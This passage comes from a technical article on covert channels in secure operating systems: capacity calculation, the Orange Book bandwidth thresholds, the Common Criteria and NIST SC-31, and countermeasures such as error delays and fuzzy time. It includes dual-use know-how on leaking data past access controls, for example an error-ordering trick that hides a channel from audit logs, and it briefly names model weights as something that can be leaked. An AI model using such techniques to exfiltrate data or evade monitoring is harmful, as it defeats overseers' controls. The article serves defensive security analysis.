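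The sender has to encode its message carefully to reach the limit. If it uses short and long replies equally often, it sends one bit every 1.5 ms on average, or 0.667 bits per millisecond. The rate is highest when about 62% of the replies are short.

The ordinary limit in this definition does not always exist. If the replies took 2 and 4 ms, for example, no transmission could last an odd number of milliseconds, so *N(t)* would keep dropping to zero. Moskowitz and Miller therefore use the *limit superior*, which in effect ignores these zeros. They also prove that for this kind of channel the equation has exactly one positive root and that the capacity is the logarithm of that root. They considered Shannon's own proof incomplete.

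A capacity figure also depends on what the analyst assumes the sender can do. If the high process could also delay the chess program's reply to 3 ms, the capacity would rise to 0.879 bits per millisecond, and if it could choose any whole number of milliseconds, the capacity would approach 1 bit per millisecond. An analyst who considered only two delays would report 694 bits per second for a channel that can leak nearly 1,000.

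### Millen's method

In the chess example a reply takes the same time whatever came before it. Most resource-exhaustion channels are different, because the sender has to fill or free the resource only when the next bit differs from the last. In 1989 Millen adapted Shannon's theory to such channels. Gligor sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. Draw a graph with a point for each state of the channel, and an arrow from each state for each symbol the sender can send. Most channels need only two states, because the state depends on the last bit sent.
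2. Find the time each arrow takes by adding up the system calls and the switches between processes.
3. Write an equation for each state, as in the chess example, that counts the transmissions starting there.
4. Find the largest *x* that satisfies the equations. The capacity is log<sub>2</sub> *x*.

Gligor analyzes a channel in Secure Xenix, using measurements from an IBM PS/2 model 80. Opening a file uses an entry in the system's inode table, and closing it can free the entry. A full table stands for 1 and a table with space stands for 0. Opening a file takes 12 ms, closing one takes 0.2 ms, and switching between processes takes 3 ms. Every bit requires two switches, from the sender to the receiver and back.

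| Table before | Bit sent | Sender | Receiver | Total with two switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | does nothing | fails to open a file | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | closes a file | opens a file and closes it again | 18.4 ms |
| Has space | 0 | does nothing | opens a file and closes it again | 18.2 ms |
| Has space | 1 | opens a file | fails to open a file | 30 ms |

Let *F(t)* be the number of transmissions of duration *t* that start with the table full, and *S(t)* the number that start with space in it. Each transmission starts with one of the two bits, so

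*F(t)* = *F(t − 18)* + *S(t − 18.4)*

*S(t)* = *S(t − 18.2)* + *F(t − 30)*

Now substitute *F(t)* = *Ax<sup>t</sup>* and *S(t)* = *Bx<sup>t</sup>*, where *A* and *B* are constants, and divide by *x<sup>t</sup>*:

*A*(1 − *x*<sup>−18</sup>) = *Bx*<sup>−18.4</sup>

*B*(1 − *x*<sup>−18.2</sup>) = *Ax*<sup>−30</sup>

Multiplying the two equations together removes the constants:

(1 − *x*<sup>−18</sup>)(1 − *x*<sup>−18.2</sup>) = *x*<sup>−48.4</sup>

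The largest root is about 1.0336. Its base-2 logarithm gives the capacity, 0.0476 bits per millisecond, or about 47.6 bits per second. (The handbook prints the root with an extra zero, as 1.00336, but its final answer is right.)

To achieve this rate, the sender should repeat the previous bit about 55% of the time, because going from a 0 to a 1 takes 30 ms and every other step takes about 18 ms. Ordinary data do not have this pattern, so the sender has to encode them first.

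This example uses 12 ms for both successful and failed attempts to open a file, but Gligor says elsewhere in the handbook that a failed attempt always takes less time. A shorter time for failures would make the capacity somewhat higher.

### The informal formula

Tsai and Gligor (1988), in *A bandwidth computation model for covert storage channels and its applications*, offered a formula that needs no equations to solve:

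*B* = *b* / (*T<sub>r</sub>* + *T<sub>s</sub>* + 2*T<sub>cs</sub>*)

Here *T<sub>s</sub>* is the average time the sender takes to set the variable, *T<sub>r</sub>* is the average time the receiver takes to read it and restore the conditions for the next bit, and *T<sub>cs</sub>* is the time for one switch between processes. The factor *b* allows for coding and is usually 1. For the inode table, the four rows average 3.05 ms for setting and 12.1 ms for reading. The two switches add 6 ms, which brings the total to 21.15 ms, so the formula gives 47.28 bits per second.

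The informal figure is one bit divided by the average of the four times in the table. It assumes that 0s and 1s are equally common and come in no particular order. Capacity is the highest rate that any way of transmitting can achieve, and a sender can transmit in this way, so a correct capacity can't be lower than the informal figure. For Gligor's second example, the upgraded-directory channel, the handbook gives a capacity of 0.512 bits per second and an informal figure of 0.572, so at least one of them must be wrong.

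The two methods agree closely on the inode table because three of the four times are nearly equal. In Gligor's experience with Secure Xenix, they differed by at most 20% when 0s and 1s took similar times. They diverge when one bit is much slower than the other, which can easily happen after a designer tries to slow the channel down. Suppose every failed attempt to open a file had to wait an extra 100 ms. The four times would become 118, 18.4, 18.2 and 130 ms, and the informal formula would give 14.1 bits per second. Millen's method would give 18.0, because a sender can avoid most of the delays by making four out of five symbols a 0. A designer relying on the informal formula would therefore overestimate how much the delay had slowed the channel.

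Gligor preferred Millen's method for this reason, and also because it requires the analyst to write down exactly how the sender and receiver would use the channel. Two people using the informal formula might make different assumptions about what the receiver has to do between bits without noticing.

### Why the estimates lean high

Both calculations assume that the channel has no noise, that no other processes are running, and that the sender and receiver spend no time coordinating. All three assumptions raise the calculated capacity, because the aim is to find the worst case. Other processes can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but a defender cannot count on them, because the machine may be a single-user workstation or a server with little traffic at night. The sender and receiver agree on a method in private, so the analyst cannot know how long coordination takes.

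The analyst should also assume that the spies use the fastest system calls that do what the channel needs. On most UNIX systems, between ten and forty calls can alter or view any given variable, but the same call can take very different times depending on what it does. Shieh (1999) reports in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* that *chsize*, which changes the size of a file, takes 0.4 ms to expand a file on Trusted Xenix (a later version of Secure Xenix) and 420 ms to shrink one. Only shrinking alters the count of free disk blocks. An analyst who used 0.4 ms for a channel through that count would greatly overestimate its capacity, and the designers might slow the whole system down unnecessarily.

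Switching between processes is harder to time, because every switch changes the conditions for the next measurement. Gligor advised repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. Two machines that differ only in memory can also give different times, because the one with less memory has to move more data to and from disk. A capacity figure therefore applies to a particular machine as well as a particular operating system. If every operation in the inode-table example ran a thousand times faster, the channel would carry 47,600 bits per second.

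Shieh found that the rates measured in experiments were lower than the estimates, and he attributed the difference to other users' work and to noise. Some channels carried less than one bit per second because using up certain resources slowed the machine so much.

### What noise does to capacity

With noise, two different transmissions can look the same on arrival, so counting distinct transmissions no longer works. Analysts use *mutual information* instead, which is the average number of bits that the receiver learns about each symbol sent. It equals *H(X)* − *H(X|Y)*, where *H(X)* measures how uncertain the receiver is about the symbol *X* beforehand, and *H(X|Y)* measures how uncertain it still is after observing the output *Y*. The capacity is the largest value of

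(*H(X)* − *H(X|Y)*) / (average time per symbol)

that the sender can reach by changing how often it uses each symbol. If there is no noise, nothing remains uncertain, and Moskowitz and Miller note that this definition then agrees with the one based on counting.

Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, works out the effect for a machine that stores a single bit. Any input from any user flips the bit. A high user sends a 1 by flipping it an odd number of times or a 0 by flipping it an even number of times, and a low user then looks at it. Let *q* be the probability that everybody else flips the bit an even number of times in the meantime. The capacity in bits per look is

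*C* = 1 + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*)

If the others do nothing, *q* is 1 and the capacity is one bit. If *q* is 0.9, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits. If *q* is 0.5, the capacity is zero, because the bit the low user sees is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Even when the capacity is zero, the high user interferes with the low user by Goguen and Meseguer's definition, because deleting the high user's inputs can change what the low user sees. Millen explains that noninterference rests on the pessimistic assumption that a spy may know or control what all the other users do. A low user who knew how often the others had flipped the bit could correct for it and recover the whole message. This is also a good reason to leave noise out of a worst-case estimate, since the spy may be able to predict what looks like noise to the analyst.

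Noise can also reduce capacity much less than it does in Millen's machine. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database with copies at several security levels, in which a low user's update goes through only if every higher user's process votes for it. A high process sends a 1 by voting against the update. To send a 0 it votes in favour, but one of the others may still vote against. An accepted update therefore always means 0, but a rejected one could mean either 0 or 1. If there are 13 other users and each rejects 5% of updates, a 0 gets through only about half of the time, but the capacity is still about a third of a bit per update.

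Information theorists call this a *Z-channel* because a diagram of its possible inputs and outputs looks like a Z. The chess channel becomes one if other people also play, since any player might have caused a long reply, but a short reply proves that the high process is not playing. Its two symbols also take different amounts of time, which makes it a *timed* Z-channel. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, consider this the basis of a large class of covert channels.

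### Several channels at once

The methods above deal with one channel at a time, but a Trojan horse can combine several. In *serial aggregation*, the sender sets several variables before giving up the processor, and the receiver then reads them all, so many bits share the same two context switches. Switching accounts for 6 of the average 21.15 ms in the inode-table example, so combining many channels of that speed could raise the informal figure from 47 to at most 66 bits per second. The gain is much larger when system calls are fast compared with switching.

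In *parallel aggregation*, a single call sets or reads several variables. Shieh's example is *creat* on Trusted Xenix, which checks for space in the inode table, then for permission under a file lock, then for space in the file table. It stops at the first check that fails and returns a different error for each. Including success, there are four possible results, so one call can deliver two bits rather than three, because a failure at the first check hides the state of the other two variables. In general, *N* variables checked in this way give log<sub>2</sub>(*N* + 1) bits per call.

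Gligor suggests a rougher estimate that assumes switching between channels takes no time and adds up the capacities of those that can run in parallel. This can overstate the total, as it would for *creat*, but overestimating is safer than underestimating. The Orange Book did not require vendors to consider aggregation, so a system could pass with each channel just under a limit even if a Trojan horse could exceed that limit by combining them.

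A sender can also transmit several bits at once. In the process-number channel, for example, it can send three bits by starting between zero and seven processes, and the receiver reads the number from the size of the gap. Larger messages spread the fixed time for switching and reading over more bits, but each extra bit doubles the number of processes that the sender may have to start. Shieh derives a formula for the best message size. If the fixed time is 50 times the time needed to start a process, the formula favours about five bits at a time, which is roughly three times as fast as sending them singly.

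Shieh argues that no finite graph can represent such a channel, because the count can rise by any amount. But the receiver needs only the size of each rise, so Moskowitz and Miller's equation for a sender with an unlimited choice of delays also applies here. The equation gives a limit of about 4.2 times the simple rate. Shieh's figure is lower partly because he allows every message as much time as the longest one.

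### Capacity and short secrets

Some channels carry a fixed amount of data and then disappear. Gligor calls them *transient* and notes that capacity normally applies only to channels that can run indefinitely. Capacity is a long-run average, so a transient channel's capacity is zero bits per second. Gligor still recommends analysing transient channels that could leak a large amount of data.

Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone cannot show whether a short secret is safe. They imagined a noiseless channel that takes 1 tick of the clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero and the capacity is zero. But the first four bits arrive without error within 15 ticks.

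That channel could leak a short PIN but not a modern encryption key, because 128 bits would take about 2<sup>128</sup> ticks. In the other, more alarming example, the channel sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, so its capacity is also zero. A spy who obtained 100 bits of a 128-bit key this way would have only 28 left to guess, which leaves about 268 million possibilities. A computer can try that many quickly.

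Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The owner of a system decides how long a message it can tolerate leaking, in how much time, and with what *fidelity*, meaning how accurately the message arrives. The limits can be tighter for more sensitive secrets. They did not suggest any values, so the criterion only provides a way to state a policy, and the owner still has to work out what a spy could do with part of a secret.

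A company might change its 128-bit keys every 30 days and require that no channel leak more than 40 bits of a key in that time. A channel that carries one bit a day indefinitely meets this criterion, because it leaks only 30 bits before the key changes. A second channel takes 1 ms to send the first bit, 2 ms for the second, 3 ms for the third, and so on. It fails, because it sends 40 bits in 0.82 seconds and the whole key in 8.3 seconds. Yet its capacity is zero, so comparing the two channels by capacity would wrongly rank it as safer.

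The limit on fidelity has to be strict, because a spy can recover a key from a copy with a few errors. A 128-bit key that arrives with six bits wrong is still about 95% accurate. If the spy doesn't know which six are wrong, there are at most 5.7 billion combinations to try, which a computer can easily do.

Moskowitz and Kang had no objection to using capacity for very long files sent over a long period, and model weights fit that description. But if a spy already has an encrypted copy of the weights, they need only the key, and the small message criterion applies again.

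## The Orange Book's bandwidth thresholds and their successors

The US Department of Defense published limits on channel rates in the Orange Book, which grew out of concern about shared computers. In October 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, assembled a task force on protecting classified data in machines that many people used at once from remote terminals. The task force reported in 1970, and the Air Force and other agencies funded research on secure systems in the following years. MITRE then drafted criteria for rating such systems, and the Department's new Computer Security Center developed them into the Orange Book, published in August 1983. Marvin Schaefer, who had studied the scheduling channel in KVM/370, was one of the book's original architects, and Steven Lipner reviewed it. In December 1985 the Department reissued the book with a few changes as a standard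 that all its branches had to use (Department of Defense, 1985).

The Department wanted to tell manufacturers which security features to build into products for general sale. It also wanted to give its own offices a scale for judging how far they could trust a system, and wording for purchasing specifications.

The Center rated a product without regard to where anyone would use it. A separate *certification* then covered the system at a particular site with a particular mission, and an official decided whether it could handle classified data there. This division made it hard to set sensible limits on covert channels, because evaluators who do not know which secrets a system will hold cannot judge what leak rate would be too high.

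### The classes from D to A1

The Orange Book has seven classes in four divisions, which range from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). Each class from C2 upwards keeps the requirements of the class below and adds more.

| Class | Main additions | Covert channel duties |
|---|---|---|
| D | None. The product failed to meet any higher class | None |
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may use their files | None |
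| C2 | The system holds each user to account through an audit log | None |
| B1 | Security labels and a mandatory policy | None |
| B2 | A formal model of the policy and a TCB built from separate modules | Search for storage channels, find the maximum bandwidth of each, and make their use auditable |
| B3 | A TCB small and simple enough to analyse, with alarms for the security administrator | Extend the search to timing channels |
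| A1 | No new functions, but a formal specification of the design | Use formal methods in the analysis, and justify every channel that remains |

A B1 system enforces a mandatory policy, but the Orange Book does not require anyone to search the system for covert channels that bypass it. A buyer who chose B1 for protection against Trojan horses was therefore protected only against those that leaked data through ordinary files and messages.

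At B2, the developer had to conduct a "thorough search" for storage channels and determine the maximum bandwidth of each by measurement or engineering estimation. The developer also had to document the results, explain the trade-offs of restricting the channels, and test any methods used to slow them. The documentation had to give the bandwidth of any storage channel whose use the audit log could not detect.

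At B3, the Department extended the required search to timing channels by deleting the word "storage" from the requirement. The audit requirement still mentions only storage channels, even at A1, the highest rating. A vendor could therefore earn that rating for a system whose logs could not reveal the use of timing channels the vendor had already found and measured.

The A1 requirement for formal methods was also looser for timing channels, which the Department allowed developers to identify informally. Gligor took the requirement to mean that developers should calculate rates by Millen's method or another based on information theory.

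Developers had to find each covert channel and report how fast it was, but the binding part of the Orange Book does not set a rate above which a product fails.

### The three figures and the reasons for them

The Orange Book gives its bandwidth thresholds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a one-page section in the second half of the book, which contains explanations and advice. The Department reasoned that slow channels are less dangerous than fast ones, but that for many channels, the techniques that reduce the rate below a certain point also slow the machine for legitimate users. It said the guideline was meant to give developers an idea of how high a "high" bandwidth is.

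The Orange Book set its upper threshold at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. The Department of Defense did not think it appropriate to call a system secure if data could leak as fast as a common device normally output it.

The Department set the next threshold at 1 bit per second. Every system that holds data at several security levels has some slow covert channels that are deeply ingrained in its design, and reducing their bandwidth could be very expensive. The Department therefore judged channels below this rate acceptable "in most application environments". It gave no calculation for the figure.

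The lowest threshold, 0.1 bits per second, concerns auditing. The Department accepted that some systems could not remove every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. But it thought a system could log the use of such channels without slowing down, so that administrators could detect a serious leak and deal with it by other means. It advised developers to provide this ability, wherever possible, for any channel that might exceed the lowest threshold.

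The table shows what the advice means in practice. The last column assumes eight bits per character and six characters per word, with no compression.

| Maximum rate of the channel | Advice | Text leaked in a day at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | A system holding several levels of data should not contain it | No upper limit |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Tolerable where removing it would cost too much performance, but auditable where possible | 180,000 words |
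| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but auditable where possible | 1,800 words |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable in most settings | 180 words |

A channel just under the 1-bit-per-second threshold could thus leak a short intelligence report every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the report, but none of the three thresholds was based on the value of the secret. The 100-bit threshold was based on the speed of a terminal, the 1-bit threshold on the performance lost by reducing bandwidth further, and the 0.1-bit threshold on the Department's belief that auditing would not slow the system much.

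The argument from terminals is the weakest of these. Taken literally, it would raise the limit whenever terminals became faster, even though faster terminals don't make a secret any safer. By 1993, Gligor was already describing 100 bits per second as the speed of old terminals, or of a person typing. The figure is better read as a rate at which a leak would be embarrassing than as an estimate of harm.

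The guideline's advice also became stricter as others restated it. In Gligor's summary, developers should if possible eliminate every channel above 0.1 bits per second, and slow any they cannot eliminate to 1 bit per second or less. The Department had asked only for the ability to audit channels between 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Gligor also treated any channel above 1 bit per second as a significant threat, whereas the Department called only channels above 100 bits per second "high".

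He wrote that the numbers were "not justified based on any specific policy". He also warned readers that the bandwidth policy could change and told them to ask the National Computer Security Center for the current one. The published thresholds may therefore differ from those evaluators were applying by the early 1990s.

### Auditing a channel

Auditing leaves a channel open but is meant to deter people from using it. The system logs security-relevant events. From class C2 upwards, each entry records the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. To detect the use of a covert channel, an auditor also needs to know which shared variable carried the data, who altered it and who viewed it.

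One approach is to log every system call that can alter or view a variable on the analyst's list of channels, along with the variable's name. Gligor explains that this is hard because the log formats of the time had no field for the variable. An auditor can sometimes infer it from an error. If a call fails because the file table is full, the caller has evidently learned that it is full. But a successful call to *creat* might come from a sender filling the table, a receiver checking for space, or an innocent user who wants a new file.

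Spies can exploit the ambiguity. Because *creat* on Trusted Xenix checks the inode table first, a file-table error also shows that the inode table had space. Suppose two spies keep the file table full all the time. The sender fills the inode table to send a 1 and leaves space in it to send a 0, so the receiver gets an inode error for a 1 and a file-table error for a 0. The log does not record successful inode checks, so an auditor who looks at the inode channel alone sees only "full" errors. The file-table channel also shows only "full" errors. Each channel seems to carry a constant signal, which contains no information, even though the order of the two errors encodes the message.

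A constant signal is also the only pattern an auditor can safely dismiss as noise. Any other pattern might carry a secret, since the sender can encrypt the data before leaking them so that they look random. For the same reason, an auditor can estimate how fast a channel carried data but generally cannot discover what the data were.

Gligor reports that he and Shieh found solutions to these problems for the storage channels of Secure Xenix, including extra fields for the log. Such a log cannot cover some timing channels. When two processors share a memory bus, for example, one process can delay another just by using memory, and a system cannot practically log every memory access.

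Even a perfect log might not deter anyone, because the Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit its covert channels, and the administrator could leave auditing off. If auditing was on and somebody read the log the next day, the data would already have leaked. The administrator could then change a leaked password or key, but could not undo the leak of a war plan to a foreign government.

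At B3 and A1, the Department of Defense also required a monitor that would immediately alert the security administrator when suspicious events passed a threshold, and would act to stop them if they continued. Gligor lists no additional audit duties for covert channels at B3. But a system had to be able to audit the use of storage channels, so on a plain reading the monitor applied to that use too. It would still have depended on recognising the events correctly, which is the difficulty Gligor describes.

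### Limits based on the threat

Gligor supported the intent of the guideline but argued that nobody could choose the right limits while designing or evaluating a product, because those limits depend on what the system will hold and how its channels behave in use. He recommended that the officials who approve a system for a particular site set the limits, and that vendors provide adjustable delays so that administrators could meet them.

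In the first, a system processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 by 512 points at eight bits per point, or about 2.1 million bits, and a job may include 10,000 images. The system's covert channel carries 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Department's threshold for "high". Leaking one image takes about three and a half minutes, so the channel leaks 17 or 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Leaking the whole collection would take over three weeks. Gligor considered this threat negligible, partly because an auditor would have plenty of time to notice the leak. He would have allowed a limit of 10,000 bits per second or even more.

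His other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour login session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second, the lowest of the Department's three figures, leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so the spy can use it for most of the session. Gligor proposed a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a whole key takes almost nine hours to leak. His two limits differ by a factor of five million, which is a strong argument against setting a single figure for every system.

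However, both examples underestimate the risk. The image calculation assumes that all the images are worth about the same. If a Trojan horse can pick out the few that matter, the relevant time is three and a half minutes rather than three weeks. Gligor made some allowance for this by suggesting that trusted software should handle particularly sensitive details, such as the source of the images.

Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion would reveal a similar flaw in the limit for the keys. At 0.002 bits per second, half of the key leaks in about four and a half hours, and a computer can easily guess the remaining 32 bits. An expired key can also be valuable, because a spy who recorded the encrypted traffic can use the key to decrypt it later. A safe limit would have to keep most of the key secret for as long as the traffic mattered.

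The range of security levels on the machine also affects the threat. Gligor suggested that a covert channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a B2 system that held only secret and top secret data, since a leak could reach only people with a secret clearance. The same rate might be unacceptable on an A1 system whose users included people with no clearance.

A limit on bandwidth alone doesn't account for how reliably spies can use a channel or how easily its use can be audited. A processor-scheduling channel might reach 300 bits per second in theory, but spies have little control over the scheduler and other programs add noise, so Gligor thought it much less likely to be used than the slow but noiseless upgraded-directory channel. But spies might use the directory channel less than a noisy channel through process numbers, because the directory channel is easier to audit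 correctly.

### Rates in evaluated systems

Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating, and its descendant XTS-300 earned B3. Multics and Trusted Xenix earned B2. Since B2 required a search only for storage channels, the Multics rating did not depend on timing channels such as the one Bob Mullen had demonstrated using page faults. That channel could send data as fast as a teletype printed it, so its bandwidth was probably close to the Department's threshold for "high".

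Gligor gives the most detailed rates, in his work on Secure Xenix, the predecessor of Trusted Xenix, and in his ranges for comparable systems. All are maximum rates on hardware of the 1980s and early 1990s.

| Channel | System | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | Most systems | 10 to 500 |
| Processor scheduling | Fast workstations | 5 to 300 |
| Inode table | Secure Xenix | 47.6 |
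| Upgraded directory | Secure Xenix | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The inode-table channel's bandwidth was below 100 bits per second but far above 1 bit per second, so under the guideline the channel needed to be audited or redesigned to be slower. The process-number and scheduling channels could be above or below 100 bits per second, depending on the system.

The upgraded-directory channel was below 1 bit per second, probably because the designers had added a three-second delay to failed attempts to remove a directory. Failures are normally faster than successes, but in Gligor's timings a successful attempt took 180 milliseconds and a failed one took 3,020. If a failure took only 20 milliseconds, the channel could carry about 6.5 bits per second. With the delay, Gligor's timings give a capacity of 0.74 bits per second by Millen's method, although the handbook prints 0.512. Both figures are within the range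 the Department considered acceptable in most settings.

Few vendors built products for B3 or A1, probably in part because of the work required. A B3 system could pass only if evaluators found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable errors in its code. For A1, according to the Department of Defense, the vendor also had to write a formal specification, show that it agreed with a mathematical model of the policy, and match its elements to the code. Covert channel analysis added to the work, taking two programmer-years for Secure Xenix. The vendor then had to control every later change to the system so that the evidence still applied.

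Demand was also weak. In the late 1980s, US policy set C2 as the minimum for government systems that handled classified or sensitive data for users with different rights. The Department required a higher class only where a risk assessment called for one, so many buyers could comply by using a product whose vendor had never looked for covert channels. Digital Equipment developed a secure virtual-machine system for its VAX computers to earn an A1 rating, but cancelled it in 1990 before general release.

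### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard that the United States and several other countries developed in the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book. It treats what a product does separately from how thoroughly evaluators have checked it. A government agency or group of buyers can describe the functions it wants in a *protection profile*, and evaluators check the product to one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

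Version 2 of the standard required covert channel analysis from EAL5 upwards. Developers had to search for channels and estimate their capacity, as they had under the Orange Book, and the search had to be more systematic at EAL6 and EAL7. In 2006, version 3 dropped this separate requirement and made covert channels part of a general vulnerability analysis. Evaluators can still examine them, but developers no longer have to produce a separate list of channels and rates just because a product is evaluated at a high assurance level.

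The Common Criteria's catalogue of functions also includes a requirement to limit the capacity of illicit information flows, but the writer of a profile or the developer sets the maximum. The Common Criteria therefore has no equivalent of the Department's three figures.

One profile from this period, for *separation kernels*, returned to something like Lampson's total isolation. A separation kernel is a very small operating system that divides a machine into compartments and lets data pass between them only along paths the owner has configured. The US National Security Agency published the profile in 2007, with assurance requirements at about the level of EAL6 and above, including covert channel analysis. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B passed an evaluation against it in 2008, but the US evaluation scheme withdrew the profile in 2011.

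### Control SC-31

The current US government rule closest to the Orange Book's duties is SC-31, a control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). NIST, the US standards agency, publishes this catalogue, and federal agencies choose protections for their systems from it.

The control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31* requires the organisation to analyse its system for potential covert channels, choosing whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both, and to estimate the maximum bandwidth of those it finds. This is close to the B2 and B3 requirements of 1983, except that the organisation does not have to make the channels auditable.

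Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions. An organisation can test some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reduce the maximum bandwidth to "organization-defined values", and measure the bandwidth of selected channels in the system's operational environment. The third addition also appears in SPARTA's *SC-31(3)*, part of a security catalogue for spacecraft. Measurements made in operation include the noise of real use, so they do not give the worst-case bandwidth.

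SC-31 is not in any of the *baselines*, the standard sets of controls that agencies start from, not even the one for high-impact systems. An agency adopts the control only if it decides that its system needs it. NIST's August 2025 release added and revised several controls but did not change SC-31, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* confirms that the baselines also stayed the same. SC-31 therefore remains optional in 2026, and NIST sets no maximum rate for those who adopt it.

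The control leaves the number to the organisation, as Gligor recommended, since the people who run a system know what it holds. But he expected them to derive the limit from an analysis of the threat, whereas the control's wording allows any value, even 10,000 bits per second for a machine full of encryption keys.

NIST considers covert channel analysis worthwhile where data might flow between security domains without permission, as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. A server that holds model weights and answers public queries is in a similar position.

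## Ways to slow, blur or remove a channel

The least disruptive countermeasures exploit a difference between how spies and ordinary users behave. A spy signalling through a full disk or a full table has to cause errors thousands of times a day, while an ordinary user hardly ever sees one. A designer can therefore slow the channel by adding a delay to each error.

### Delays in error paths

Gligor recommends delays mainly for these resource-exhaustion channels. If the delay is in the code that returns the error, the system slows down only when somebody uses the channel.

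The delay needed to slow a channel may be long. By Millen's method, cutting the inode-table channel in Secure Xenix from 47.6 bits per second to 1 bit per second would require a delay of about 6.3 seconds after every failed attempt to open a file.

A delay remains effective as machines get faster. If every operation in the example ran a thousand times faster, the 6.3-second delay would still limit the channel to about 2.4 bits per second.

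Deciding where in the code to put the delay is harder than it looks. Gligor gives the example of a flag that UNIX keeps for each inode, which five system calls reach through nine paths. Delays in three functions deep inside the kernel would cover all nine, but each delay would have to be long enough for the fastest call that uses the function, so slower calls would wait longer than necessary. A delay closer to the system call interface can be set for each call separately. However, it may not be possible to identify the channel at that level, because *creat* can return the same error for a full inode table as for a full file table. Gligor recommends putting the delay at the highest level where the channels can still be distinguished.

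The adjustable delays he recommended also suit an operating system that runs on several kinds of hardware, and they let administrators see how much each delay slows the system.

### Random identifiers and added noise

Delays are a poor remedy for event-count channels because they would also slow normal programs, which make the same calls all the time. For the process-number channel, which can reach 500 bits per second, Gligor recommends picking each new number at random from those not in use, so that a gap between numbers no longer reveals how many processes were created. He considers both the remaining bandwidth and the system overhead negligible, which gives this countermeasure one of the best trade-offs available.

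Random process numbering works only if the numbers are hard to predict and the range is large. If the range is too small, Gligor suggests also delaying the calls that read a process's number. Random numbering also doesn't stop a high process from using up all the available numbers, which is a resource-exhaustion channel that needs a separate delay.

A cruder way to add noise is to run extra processes that alter a channel's variable at random. Tsai and Gligor calculated that these processes, like the work of other users, can cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%. A 75% cut would leave the inode-table channel at about 12 bits per second, still far above 1 bit per second. The Orange Book's thresholds are factors of 10 and 100 apart, so dividing a rate by four often leaves a channel in the same band. The extra processes also take up machine time even when no one is spying.

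Databases can use a similar method. Course slides from UC Davis describe aborting transactions at random so that a low-clearance user learns less from each failure. As a result, some transactions that would have succeeded fail, and their owners have to try again.

### Dividing a resource by space or time

A designer can remove a channel by ending the sharing that causes it. If each security level has its own fixed portion of memory, a high process that fills its portion has no effect on how much memory a low process can get. But one level may then run short while another has memory to spare. Gligor warns that dividing up memory or the kernel's internal tables can slow a system significantly, but says that designers can divide the names of UNIX's message queues and similar objects by level with few drawbacks, presumably because names are plentiful.

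Some hardware can't be divided this way, such as the *bus*, the wires that connect all of a machine's processors to its memory. Gligor suggests dividing the bus by time instead. The scheduler lets processes run at the same time only if they have the same security level, so a high and a low process never compete for the bus.

This mode wastes little processor time if there are always enough processes at one level to fill every processor, but if every waiting process has a different level, it leaves all but one processor idle. Gligor suggests that administrators should be able to switch the mode on and off, and that trusted processes could be exempt if somebody has shown that they do not exploit covert channels.

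Whether to accept such drawbacks depends on how much leakage the owner can tolerate. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that even low-bandwidth channels are unacceptable in many applications, and called for fundamental changes in how designers build systems with several security levels. At the extreme, each level gets its own computer, and the owner gives up the savings from sharing one.

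### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment ran into the bus problem while building the VAX security kernel, its secure virtual-machine system. In each millisecond, a high process could send a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by staying off it. A low process on another processor read the bits by making requests constantly and counting how many finished in each millisecond. The channel carried at least 1,000 bits per second, ten times the Orange Book's threshold for "high" bandwidth. Digital wanted a remedy that would work on hardware it already sold.

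Wei-Ming Hu's solution was to deprive the receiver of an accurate clock. Hu (1992) describes *fuzzy time*, which he first presented in 1991, as a collection of techniques for adding noise to every clock available to a process. The low process in the bus attack can still count its finished requests exactly, but it learns little from the count unless it knows how much time has passed.

Blurring the system clock isn't enough, because a program can tell the time from many other things. A disk that takes a predictable time to reply is a clock, and so is a terminal or a network connection. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, explains how the VAX kernel dealt with them:

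1. The kernel intercepts every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal, a reply from a disk, or the arrival of data from a device.
2. It holds these events until the next tick of a *fuzzy clock*, whose ticks come at random intervals, and then delivers them all together.
3. It updates the time that a program can read only on these ticks, and rounds it to the nearest tenth of a second.

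The ticks that delivered incoming events were 20 milliseconds apart on average, so the low process received about 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. In principle the sender could make up for this by using more than two levels of bus traffic, but the number of levels doubles with each extra bit per signal. To get back to 1,000 bits per second, each signal would have to carry 20 bits, and the receiver would have to distinguish about a million levels.

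The random intervals also make it hard for the high and low processes to synchronize. Each processor has its own fuzzy clock, so the high process can't predict when the low one will take its next reading.

Hu reported that fuzzy time cut the bus channel to less than 10 bits per second. This reduction of more than 99% needed no new hardware and used only 5 to 6% of processor time on benchmarks that ran several programs at once.

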